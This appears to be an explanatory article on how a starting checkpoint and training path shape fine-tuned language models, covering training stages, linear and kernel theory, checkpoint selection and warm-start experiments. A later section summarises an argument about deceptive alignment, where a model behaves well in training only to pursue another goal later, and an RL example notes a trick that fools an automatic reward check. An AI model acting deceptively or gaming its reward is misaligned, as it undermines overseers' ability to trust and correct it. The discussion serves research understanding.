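# How the starting checkpoint shapes a fine-tuned model

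## Checkpoints, training stages and the meaning of path dependence

A starting checkpoint is a set of saved numbers from which a new training run of a neural network begins. In training from scratch, the run begins from random numbers instead. Developers of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually train from scratch once and then build many later models on the result. A later model's behavior therefore comes partly from its own training data and partly from the model it was built on. How much comes from each is an empirical question that matters for both safety and ability, because a later model can inherit faults as well as skills.

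### Weights, loss and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Write θ for the whole list. Training needs a score for how wrong the network currently is, and that score is the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact comes next in a text. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

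θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, batchₜ)

Here batchₜ is the small set of texts used at step t, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The slopes depend on the current weights, so the same batch will in general change two networks with different weights in different ways. This is the simplest reason why the starting point could affect the end point, though enough further training might still bring both networks to the same behaviour.

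A checkpoint is the value of θ saved at one moment of training. Training software often also saves the optimizer state, which holds the running averages of past slopes that most modern versions of gradient descent use. Many fine-tuning runs load only θ from the checkpoint, but some runs load the optimizer state too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, lists a second training stage that loads both.

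Developers reuse checkpoints mostly because of cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for a 32-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. On a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, the general-purpose base model took about 47 days and the stages that made it into an assistant took about 9. Together they cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone who starts from the released base model skips the 47 days. Many people build on released models in this way. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and traced the family trees that connect fine-tuned models to their parents.

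### The usual stages

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general collection of text. For Olmo 3, this was a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources.

Midtraining continues the prediction task on different text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with specialised data mixed into general data. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the name reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Olmo 3's midtraining covers 100 billion tokens, with much mathematics and code. Its developers also included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the later stages. A shorter stage on long documents follows.

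Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to a prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The starting checkpoint enters this stage twice: the weights begin there, and the loss measures every change against it.

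In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training uses a reward, such as a check that a sum is correct, to make some answers more likely. The starting checkpoint therefore also shapes the training data, because the model can receive reward only for answers it already produces occasionally.

Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. In OLMo 2, SFT starts from the midtraining endpoint, DPO from the final SFT model and RL from the final DPO model. Several models can also start from the same checkpoint. The Olmo 3 developers used one base model to make a reasoning model (Think), a model that answers directly (Instruct) and a set of models trained with RL but without SFT or DPO (RL-Zero).

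### What passes through weights and what passes through data

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining both start from an earlier model's weights. Continued pretraining keeps training the model to predict text, using a new or larger collection, while fine-tuning trains it on a narrower task or behaviour. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a child model as the result of fine-tuning its parent's parameters on data from a single task.

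In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's written outputs or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student does not need the teacher's weights and can start from random weights or an unrelated checkpoint. It can also have a different architecture, whereas a developer who loads weights directly cannot freely choose the architecture. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived from another only if it takes the other's weights, so shared architecture or code does not qualify.

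A new model can inherit from an old one through its weights or through data it generates. A model that starts from the old weights inherits everything the old model had, including untested features, and training then alters some of it. Training on the old model's outputs passes on only what shows in its responses to the chosen prompts.

Many models inherit habits through both weights and data. Olmo 3 Instruct begins its SFT stage from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, and it also trains on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, in its DPO stage, by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1's weights, so any habits Instruct picked up from GPT-4.1 came through data, while those it shares with the Think model could have come through weights.

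Ettinger and colleagues compared a 7B Instruct checkpoint with and without this warm start. It averaged 47.8 on ten benchmarks with the warm start and 44.5 without it, and the warm-started model's answers stayed short and free of leftover reasoning text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the warm-started model had also been trained on all of the Think examples. It does show that an ability can carry over from earlier training while the accompanying style disappears.

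A family tree with one parent per model records only the weight channel. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that real lineage graphs have several parents per model and that current software only partly records them. Anyone who finds the same flaw in two models has to check both channels before attributing it to the checkpoint.

### Path dependence

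The term "path dependence" comes from economics and history. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, applied it to neural networks. It defines training as path-dependent to the degree that the model's behaviour depends on how the run was set up and how learning progressed. In the most path-dependent case, what a network learns early persists and influences what it learns later, while in the least, late training overwrites what the network learned early and every run produces much the same model.

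The post offers two plainer questions: how well does a model in the middle of training predict the finished one, and how well does one run predict another with slightly different settings? High path dependence would mean that the first prediction is good and the second is poor, but the post leaves open whether one gets better as the other gets worse. It also groups these two properties with several others on the guess, labeled as unproven, that all of them occur together.

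A more exact version separates the ingredients. Write the final model as

θ_final = Train(θ₀, (d₁, d₂, …, dₙ), s)

with θ₀ the starting weights, d₁ to dₙ the training examples in the order in which the model meets them, and s the seed, the number that fixes the remaining random choices. Path dependence then takes three forms, each with its own experiment:

- Dependence on the start: change θ₀ and keep the examples, their order and the seed.
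- Dependence on the order: keep the start and the same set of examples, and rearrange them.
- Dependence on the seed: change s and nothing else.

In each case, the comparison is of the models' behaviour on some test, because two models can behave the same way even if all their weights differ.

In practice, one seed often sets several things. In a run from scratch, it usually determines both the initial weights and the shuffle of the data. In the fine-tuning runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it set the shuffle and the initial values of the small extra matrices that the method trains. It helps to reserve "order" for deliberate arrangements and to count the random shuffle as part of the seed. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) isolated the effect of deliberate order by training two models from the same checkpoint, one on web text and then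 safety text, and the other on the same two blocks in reverse order.

Researchers can also study the effects of a seed's initial weights and data order separately. *PolyPythias* (2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable across them, with some exceptions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used variants of these runs that changed only the initial weights or only the data order. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning stayed similar in both cases, though perhaps a little less so when the order changed.

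In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained small six-layer networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each on a new task about angles. The fine-tuning questions involved either cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere, and the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. When they combined each of ten sets of initial weights with each of ten data orders, a run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights would do with other orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its order would do with other initial weights (0.02). Good results depended on the particular combination of weights and order. The estimate is rough because each combination was run only once, but if it holds, there may be no general answer to how much of the outcome is due to the initial weights alone.

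### Why seeds are the yardstick

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two checkpoints on the same data and they score 60 and 66. The gap means little until the developer knows how much the score from a single checkpoint varies when the run is repeated with a new seed. An effect of the starting checkpoint or the order of training has to be clearly larger than that variation.

Results can vary a lot from one training run to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on identical data. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-weight Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the estimated error from the choice of the benchmark's 1,000 questions was ±3.4 percentage points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice that.

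*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on security advisories. Two arms of the experiment contained the same rows, repeated equally often but shuffled differently, and they differed by 13 points on one measure. Two runs of a single arm differed by as much as 10.8 points, so a reader could easily mistake variation between runs for a strong effect of order.

The better design uses several starting checkpoints and several fine-tuning seeds for each. Dividing the variance between checkpoints by the variance within them gives a ratio called F, which is near 1 when the checkpoint makes no difference. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge whether one sentence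 follows from another. On test sets built to catch shortcuts, F ranged from about 5 to 25. Five checkpoints is a small sample, and the team offered its significance figures only as a rough guide, but ratios that large are hard to explain by fine-tuning noise.

Yang and Park used the same design with seven checkpoints and fourteen fine-tuning seeds, and attributed 89.9% of the variance to the pretraining run. They had picked the seven checkpoints to span good and bad performers, which raises that share. With 43 checkpoints drawn at random, the share was 73.6%, which is probably the fairer estimate.

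### Equal scores, different models

Ordinary test scores often miss these differences. The BERT models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test but differed more on the harder ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Something other than the data must then determine which of these models training produces, and the starting point is one candidate.

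Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this rate. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.25 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 53%. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on the value of D at which the fitting began.

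Two checkpoints may give the same output for every possible input and still behave differently after the same further training. In an invented network with three weights, u, a and b, the length of the model's answers is u × a, and the firmness with which it refuses dangerous requests is u × b, so both behaviours depend on the shared weight u. Checkpoint A has u = 1, a = 1 and b = 1. Checkpoint B has u = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Both score 1 on length and 1 on refusal.

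We now fine-tune both in small steps until answers are half as long. The data contains no refusal examples, so b does not change. The slope for u is proportional to a, and the slope for a is proportional to u.

| | Before: length, refusal | Weights after fine-tuning | After: length, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1, 1 | u = 0.71, a = 0.71, b = 1 | 0.5, 0.71 |
| Checkpoint B | 1, 1 | u = 1.95, a = 0.26, b = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.98 |

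In A, the two slopes are equal, so u and a shrink together. Refusal shrinks with u, even though the training didn't target refusal. In B, the slope for a is initially four times as steep as the slope for u, so nearly all the change is in a, and refusal barely changes.

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. Checkpoints that scored within about one point of each other after SFT lost different amounts of refusal under identical DPO, though the cause in a billion-weight network may differ from the cause in the toy model.

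Yang and Park found the problem at the pretraining stage. Across 278 runs that differed only in seed, the final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed-city questions after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07, about chance, to 0.50. They then tried to repair two poor networks using a good one. Training the poor networks to match the good one's next-token probabilities raised their agreement with it on the most likely token from 81% to about 84%, but left their accuracy after fine-tuning at 0.07. Training them to match the good network's internal activations more closely raised that accuracy to 0.27 and 0.28. The networks were tiny, their world was artificial, and even the second method only partly repaired them. But standard distillation trains a network on a teacher's outputs on ordinary text, and in this case matching those outputs did not transfer the property that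 determined how the network would respond to later training.

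## Theory: when the starting weights decide the solution

For very simple models, mathematicians can work out exactly which solution gradient descent reaches from a given start.

### The exact fit nearest to the start

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. The weights w fit every training example exactly if Xw = y, where each row of the table X holds one example's inputs and the list y holds the target outputs. If there are more weights than examples, many choices of w satisfy this equation.

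Gradient descent on the squared error, ½‖Xw − y‖², uses the slopes Xᵀ(Xw − y). This expression is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, and no step moves them in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. Suppose training reaches an exact fit. Any other exact fit differs from it only in a perpendicular direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the other fit lies farther from the starting weights w₀. With small enough steps, gradient descent ends at

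w_final = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

where X⁺, the pseudoinverse of X, turns the initial errors into the smallest change of weights that removes them.

Take one training example, x = (1, 1) with target y = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. From (0, 0), the model predicts 0, which is 2 too low. The slopes for the two weights are equal, so both rise by 1 to (1, 1). From (3, 0), the model predicts 3, which is 1 too high, and both weights fall by 0.5 to (2.5, −0.5). On the new input (1, −1), the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 3. The starting weights already gave these predictions, and training could not change them because the new input is perpendicular to the training input.

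The starting weights stop mattering if the data determines every weight. A second example at (1, −1) with target 0 would bring both runs to (1, 1). Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, has a similar effect because it leaves a single best solution. In this example that solution has two equal weights, and a long enough run reaches it from any starting weights. Logistic regression with such a penalty also has a single best solution, which makes it a useful control in experiments.

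The order of the examples does not matter here either, as long as training keeps returning to all of them until they all fit. The solution therefore depends on the starting weights but not on the shuffle. Two runs from one checkpoint could agree perfectly, and you still could not infer from them what another checkpoint would have produced.

### Why distance to the target is a poor guide

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, showed that fine-tuning can work better from a checkpoint whose weights are farther from the ideal ones than from a closer one. They assumed that pretraining had found the exact weights θ_S for a first task and that fine-tuning then fitted a few examples of a second task with true weights θ_T. The remaining error comes only from the part of θ_T − θ_S that is perpendicular to the fine-tuning inputs. That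 part adds more error when new inputs vary more strongly in its direction.

They tested this in a model with 1,000 weights, where inputs varied strongly in 50 directions and weakly in the other 950. They compared two starts equally far from the target. The first matched the target in the 50 strong directions, and the second matched it in the 950 weak ones. With very few examples, the first start did better because it was already correct in the strong directions, where wrong weights add most to the error. With more examples, the second did better, and its error fell to zero well before there were 1,000 examples, because it was wrong only in the strong directions, which training examples soon cover.

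The same team fine-tuned models from one handwritten-digit task to another, for instance from distinguishing 2s and 3s to distinguishing 5s and 6s. With 15 training examples, distance between the weights explained 68% of the variance in accuracy across task pairs, while their formula, which includes how the inputs vary, explained 89%. With 30 examples, the figures were 62% and 69%, so the formula's advantage shrank with more data.

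Depth changes the answer again. A deep linear network multiplies several tables of weights together, so it can represent nothing that a single layer can't, but gradient descent moves through it differently. Shachaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the initial weights, fine-tuning such a network also rescales the part of the start that the data leaves alone. For the example above, with the start (3, 0), their formula gives these end points:

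| Layers | Weights after fine-tuning | Prediction on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, −0.5) | 3 |
| 2 | (2.33, −0.33) | 2.66 |
| Infinitely many | (2, 0) | 2 |

If the true weights are (2, 0), the infinitely deep network has recovered them from one example, because its starting weights already had the right direction and needed only a change in length. If the same network starts at (2, 1), which is just as far from (2, 0), it ends at about (1.33, 0.67) instead. Whether a checkpoint is "close" to a task therefore depends on the architecture as well as the weights.

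### Lazy and rich training

Real networks are not linear in their weights, but over a short enough distance they nearly are. For weights θ close to the start θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The slopes ∇f(x; θ₀) now act as a fixed set of features of the input x, and training only chooses how to combine them. The minimum-distance result applies again, and the starting weights determine both the original predictions and the features. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the weights move far enough to change the features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that very wide networks become lazy under the standard scaling, and that the regime depends on the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width relative to each other.

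The main tool for the lazy regime is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the three-weight network from the previous section, two checkpoints with identical behavior lost different amounts of refusal when training halved the length of their answers. Calculated from the starting weights alone, the kernel predicts a drop in refusal of 0.25 for checkpoint A and 0.03 for checkpoint B. The actual drops were 0.29 and 0.02. The predictions are not exact because the slopes change during training, but they correctly identify A as the more fragile checkpoint before any fine-tuning.

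Some fine-tuning of language models seems to be close to lazy. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a regression with a fixed kernel and uses the kernel's properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) measured a related kernel in Meta's LLaMA 3-8B before and after fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions. The similarity between the two measurements, where 1 means an unchanged pattern, had a median of 0.98 and stayed above 0.95 at every depth and position measured. Nearly all the change came in the first pass through the data. The paper treats the kernel theory as a predictive model rather than an exact description, because the kernel moves early in training by an amount that depends on the task.

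The kind of fine-tuning matters too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared SFT with RL in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Across several models, RL barely changed the internal features of the starting checkpoint, while SFT changed them substantially more. The two papers used different measures and tasks, so this doesn't contradict the LLaMA result, but it does mean that neither "lazy" nor "rich" describes all post-training. Training settings can also be an unreliable guide to the regime. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) studied a scaling factor that should move a network from lazy to rich. It found that in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the factor's apparent effect can be confounded with the effects of other settings.

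### Reusing features or learning new ones

A lazy model can only recombine the features it inherited, while a rich model may discard them. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this tension in a diagonal linear network, one of the simplest models that can be either lazy or rich. For the d-th input, the network multiplies a hidden weight w_d by an output weight v_d to get a coefficient β_d, and it has a mirrored set of weights for negative coefficients. It multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results to make its prediction.

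Pretraining teaches the network a task in which only some of the inputs matter. Before fine-tuning, the team resets the output weights to a common value γ and balances the network's two halves so that it predicts zero for every input. This erases the old predictions, so pretraining can affect the new task only through the hidden weights. The team varies γ, as well as the overall size c and relative scale λ of the random weights from which pretraining began. The relative scale λ runs from −1, when the output layer holds all the initial size, to +1, when the hidden layer does.

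Under the theorem, fine-tuning ends at the exact fit with the smallest total penalty, where each coefficient has its own penalty curve and threshold. When a coefficient is well below its threshold, the penalty grows like the coefficient's square, which favours spreading weight over many inputs. Well above the threshold, the penalty grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favours using few inputs. Pretraining sets the thresholds. When c and γ are close to zero, the threshold for input d is 2(1 + λ) times the size of its pretrained coefficient, so inputs that mattered in pretraining carry a smaller penalty when used again.

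Different combinations of the three settings produce four regimes. The table applies them to one fine-tuning example, x = (1, 2) with target 2, after pretraining gave the coefficients (4, 1). In the last row, λ is −0.9, and c and γ are close to zero.

| Regime | Penalty | Coefficients after fine-tuning | Best when the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of absolute coefficients | (0, 1) | Uses a few inputs that pretraining did not |
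| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Squares, each divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient | (1, 0.5) | Uses the same inputs as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of squares | (0.4, 0.8) | Has nothing to gain from pretraining |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the first two | about (0.68, 0.66) | Uses a small part of pretraining's inputs |

All four rows fit the example exactly. The third regime appears when c or γ is very large. Pretraining is useless there, however good it was, because the old features no longer influence the choice of solution.

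No setting gives full reuse and full feature learning together. Anguita and colleagues measure reuse by how steeply the penalty falls as the pretrained coefficient grows, from 0 (no dependence) to −1 (inverse proportion). They measure feature learning by how the penalty grows with the new coefficient, from 1 (in proportion, the sparse and rich case) to 2 (quadratically, the lazy case). They prove that the two numbers always sum to between 1 and 2. Full reuse (−1) is therefore possible only in the lazy case (2), and the sparse and rich case (1) allows no reuse (0). The fourth regime is a compromise, with values such as −0.5 and 1.5.

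They also derived a formula for the error on new inputs. It takes the three settings, the share of inputs that each task uses, the overlap between the tasks and the number of fine-tuning examples per input. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that reduces the problem of estimating very many coefficients to estimating one from a noisy reading. The noise level and the total error depend on each other, so the method solves for both at once. The method isn't fully rigorous, but simulated networks followed the predicted curves.

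In this model, the relative scale λ affects only how the network divides the pretrained solution between its two layers, not which solution pretraining finds. This division changes what fine-tuning learns. Two networks with different λ can therefore agree on every input before fine-tuning and still generalise differently after the same fine-tuning, like checkpoints A and B of the three-weight network.

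To test this in deep networks, the team trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs and fine-tuned it to separate the other two, repeating this for fifty random pairs. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts for a negative λ, and larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it. Smaller output-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. The trend for the early layers held with a different optimiser, a different dataset and a 60/40 split of the classes, and it mostly held in small Transformers that learned modular arithmetic. But the individual settings did not always rank in the predicted order, and the experiments could not control how many features the image tasks shared, so the results support the direction of the effect more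 than the formula.

Resetting the predictions to zero simplifies the mathematics, but many fine-tuning runs keep the old output layer. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) leaves the pretrained predictions in place. The solution is again the exact fit nearest to the start, but under a different measure of distance. As the imbalance between the layers shrinks to zero, an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign adds nothing to this distance, so its old size hardly matters, while a new coefficient adds its full size.

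Pretraining can save a lot of data in fine-tuning. Suppose a task depends on s out of d possible inputs, and pretraining has found all but m of those s, with the right signs and no irrelevant extras. Without noise, on the order of s + m log d examples are enough, because only the missing inputs require a search through all d. With noisy data, the team had to stop training early to avoid fitting the noise. Under their conditions, the stopped model contained every relevant input. It could still contain irrelevant inputs inherited from pretraining, but fine-tuning added no new ones.

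### Choosing a checkpoint by free energy

If two checkpoints can look alike and respond differently to fine-tuning, a developer would like to measure the difference in advance. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, proposed a quantity called free energy. It is low when a checkpoint has many good solutions for the new task close by. For a new task with m examples,

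F = −log ∫ exp(−m K(w)) φ(w) dw

where K(w) is the loss of the weights w on the new task, φ(w) is a prior weighting over weights, and the integral covers a small region around the checkpoint. Weights with a low loss add a lot to the integral and weights with a high loss add almost nothing.

For large m, the free energy is roughly m K* + c log m, where K* is the lowest loss in the region and c measures complexity. Complexity is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged. The two terms can favor different checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A has K* = 0.10 and c = 60, and checkpoint B has K* = 0.12 and c = 40. B has the lower free energy as long as m / log m is below 1,000, or up to about 9,100 examples. With more data, A has the lower free energy because its better fit outweighs its greater complexity.

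Developers usually don't have the new task's data during pretraining. Munn and Wei proved that a similar quantity, calculated from the pretraining data alone, sets an upper limit on the free energy for the new task. The result requires the pretraining data to cover everything in the new task. If the pretraining data has only pictures of horses and the new task has only cars, the limit is infinite and is no use to the developer.

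They tested the pretraining version on ResNet-18, with 64 image classes for pretraining and 20 others for fine-tuning. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered the free energy and raised accuracy after fine-tuning. Across many checkpoints, the correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 with the full fine-tuning data and −0.89 with five examples for each of five classes. The next best measure, geometric complexity, reached −0.77 and −0.44. Pretraining loss often didn't help predict accuracy because it ended up at similar values under different settings, as it also did in Yang and Park's small networks.

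The experiments do not establish that free energy can be used to pick the better of two checkpoints that differ only in their seed, because they compared training settings and the main plots average over five seeds. Most of the network's weights also changed very little in these tests, because the body had a much smaller learning rate than the new output layer. The proof connects free energy to accuracy only if the fine-tuning is Bayesian, meaning it averages over many possible sets of weights instead of following gradient descent to one. According to the paper, the calculation also remains difficult for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

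### The distance to language models

The linear results describe runs that continue until the training error is zero. Developers often fine-tune a language model for only a few passes over the data and stop before then, so the model may never reach the nearest exact fit, even if one exists. They also use optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, and they often add weight decay. Both change which solution training moves towards.

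Shachaf and colleagues and, for most of their results, Anguita and colleagues also assume that pretraining found the true solution to its task, but pretraining of large language models usually stops far from the lowest loss they could reach. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that this makes their fine-tuning more path-dependent, though its author wrote it in about two hours and offers the idea as a hypothesis to test.

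The largest gap between the theory and language models is probably in what counts as a "feature". In a diagonal network, a feature is one input coordinate, so it is easy to count how many two tasks share. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model. Honesty and refusal of dangerous requests are not single coordinates, and a developer can't calculate in advance how much a set of refusal examples overlaps with what a checkpoint has already learned. So the theory can explain how a checkpoint could matter and in which direction some settings should shift the result, but it can't predict the size of the effect for a particular language model or guarantee that there is one.

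### High and low path dependence in the alignment argument

Alignment researchers face the same problem with goals in place of coefficients. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) concerns models that would behave well in training only as a means to some other end, and would stop once they could get away with it. The argument has three premises:

1. Training tasks will eventually be so varied that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can score well on all of them.
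2. At least three kinds of model would have this understanding. One has the developers' goal built in. One has a pointer to it, such as "whatever these people want". One has an unrelated long-term goal and plays along because doing so serves that goal.
3. All three behave identically in training, so the training data can't decide between them, and something else about the training process must.

Under high path dependence, the solution depends on the sequence of intermediate models, so predicting it requires reasoning through that sequence. Hubinger assumes that a model first picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal, like going to the right of the screen in a game where the coin is always on the right. To end with the goal built in, training would have to perfect these stand-ins before the model learns how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because each further correction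 improves performance less than the last, and less than better knowledge of the world would. A pointer to the goal also needs many small corrections. But training can improve performance a lot in one short step by extending a stand-in into a long-term goal, because a model that understands its training then has a reason to score as well as it can. After that step, no error remains to correct the goal, so the model keeps whatever stand-in it had at that moment.

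Under low path dependence, the result of training depends on the final objective and which solutions that fit it are simplest, not on the intermediate models. By Hubinger's count, there is about one way to have exactly the intended goal, several ways to point to it, and very many unrelated long-term goals that would lead to the same behaviour in training. A simple unrelated goal also takes less to specify than a complicated intended one. Deceptive models need extra reasoning each time they act, which would be a disadvantage if training favoured fast computation, but Hubinger expects the preference for simplicity to be stronger.

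Hubinger expected deception by default in both cases, but they call for different remedies. With high path dependence, a developer could examine a checkpoint before the model's goals settle, correct it or choose another, and expect the change to last. With low path dependence, later training would erase that change, and only changing the objective or training method would help. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and presented the two cases as ends of a continuum.

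The best evidence for the low end in that talk comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), which compares two ways of getting a network that fits its training data. The first is ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. The second is to draw random weights repeatedly, without training, and keep only the draws that fit. The second method has no training path, so if both methods produce the same functions equally often, the path can't matter much.

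In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million small networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and recorded how each network labelled 100 new ones. They estimated the random-draw probabilities with an approximation that holds for very wide networks. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 images, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and random draws. For these labellings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Other small networks gave similar results on clothing images, film reviews and radar data. They conclude that the bias towards simple, accurate functions is mostly present before training begins, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size.

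This is strong evidence about small networks that start from random weights, but much weaker evidence about checkpoints, because a pretrained checkpoint is not a typical random draw. In the two-weight model, a run from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), but a million runs from small random weights would not reveal this effect of the start, because they would all end close to (1, 1). The result also doesn't support the counting step directly, because Mingard and colleagues measured how much of the space of weights produces each function, and the number of goals that one can describe in words may be a poor estimate of that.

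### When a model produces its own training data

The argument so far treats the training data as fixed, but in RL the data also depends on the starting checkpoint.

Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem by method A 18% of the time, by method B 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the same reward. In the simplest form of RL, where the model has one adjustable score per option, training at first raises A's score nine times as fast as B's, because A succeeds nine times as often. A's lead keeps growing despite the equal rewards. A checkpoint with the two percentages swapped would end up relying on B. If A is a real solution and B is a trick that fools the automatic check, the starting checkpoint determines which one the final model uses. This process doesn't require new features, so RL can leave a model's features almost unchanged, as *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found,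 and still produce results that depend heavily on the starting checkpoint.

A listener at Hubinger's talk asked whether the argument covers models that can influence their own future training. Hubinger answered that the situation is basically the same, because one can count everything up to the first chance to do irreversible harm as training and everything after it as deployment. That addresses the worry that training never really ends, but not the example above. By the time the model reaches that first chance, its starting checkpoint has already influenced which examples it learned from. The low-dependence argument doesn't account for that influence, since it uses only the final objective and the simplicity of solutions.

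## Experiments that compare continued training with training from scratch

The theory shows how starting weights can determine which solution a network learns, but not how often this happens in practical networks. The simplest test is to train two networks on the same final data, one from an earlier checkpoint and one from random weights, and compare them on new examples. Starting from the checkpoint has usually made results worse in image networks, but has made little difference or helped in language models.

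### The warm-start gap

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) consider a company that receives new data every day and wants to update yesterday's model instead of training a new one. They split a set of labelled images at random into two halves, so the task was the same in both. One network trained on the first half until it converged, then continued on all the images. Another trained on all the images starting from random weights.

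The table gives accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The results for training from scratch come first, followed by those for the warm start.

| Images | ResNet-18 | Three-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 78.0 / 74.4 | 39.4 / 36.1 | 33.8 / 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 41.4 / 35.0 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 10.2 / 9.9 |
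| SVHN (digits on houses) | 93.6 / 93.5 | 76.7 / 69.4 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

Most of the gaps for the two neural networks are several times the variation between runs, which was about one point or less. The exception is ResNet-18 on SVHN, though with plain SGD it lost 1.9 points there too. The warm-started networks still improved in the second stage. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 rose from the 70.5% it had scored after the first half of the data, but it ended below the ResNet trained from scratch, even though both fit their training images perfectly.

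Logistic regression is the control because its loss has no separate local minima. Ash and Adams found no significant damage from warm starting it, so training in two stages is not harmful in itself. The harm seems to occur only in models with many different solutions that fit the data, which is also where, in theory, the starting point can matter.

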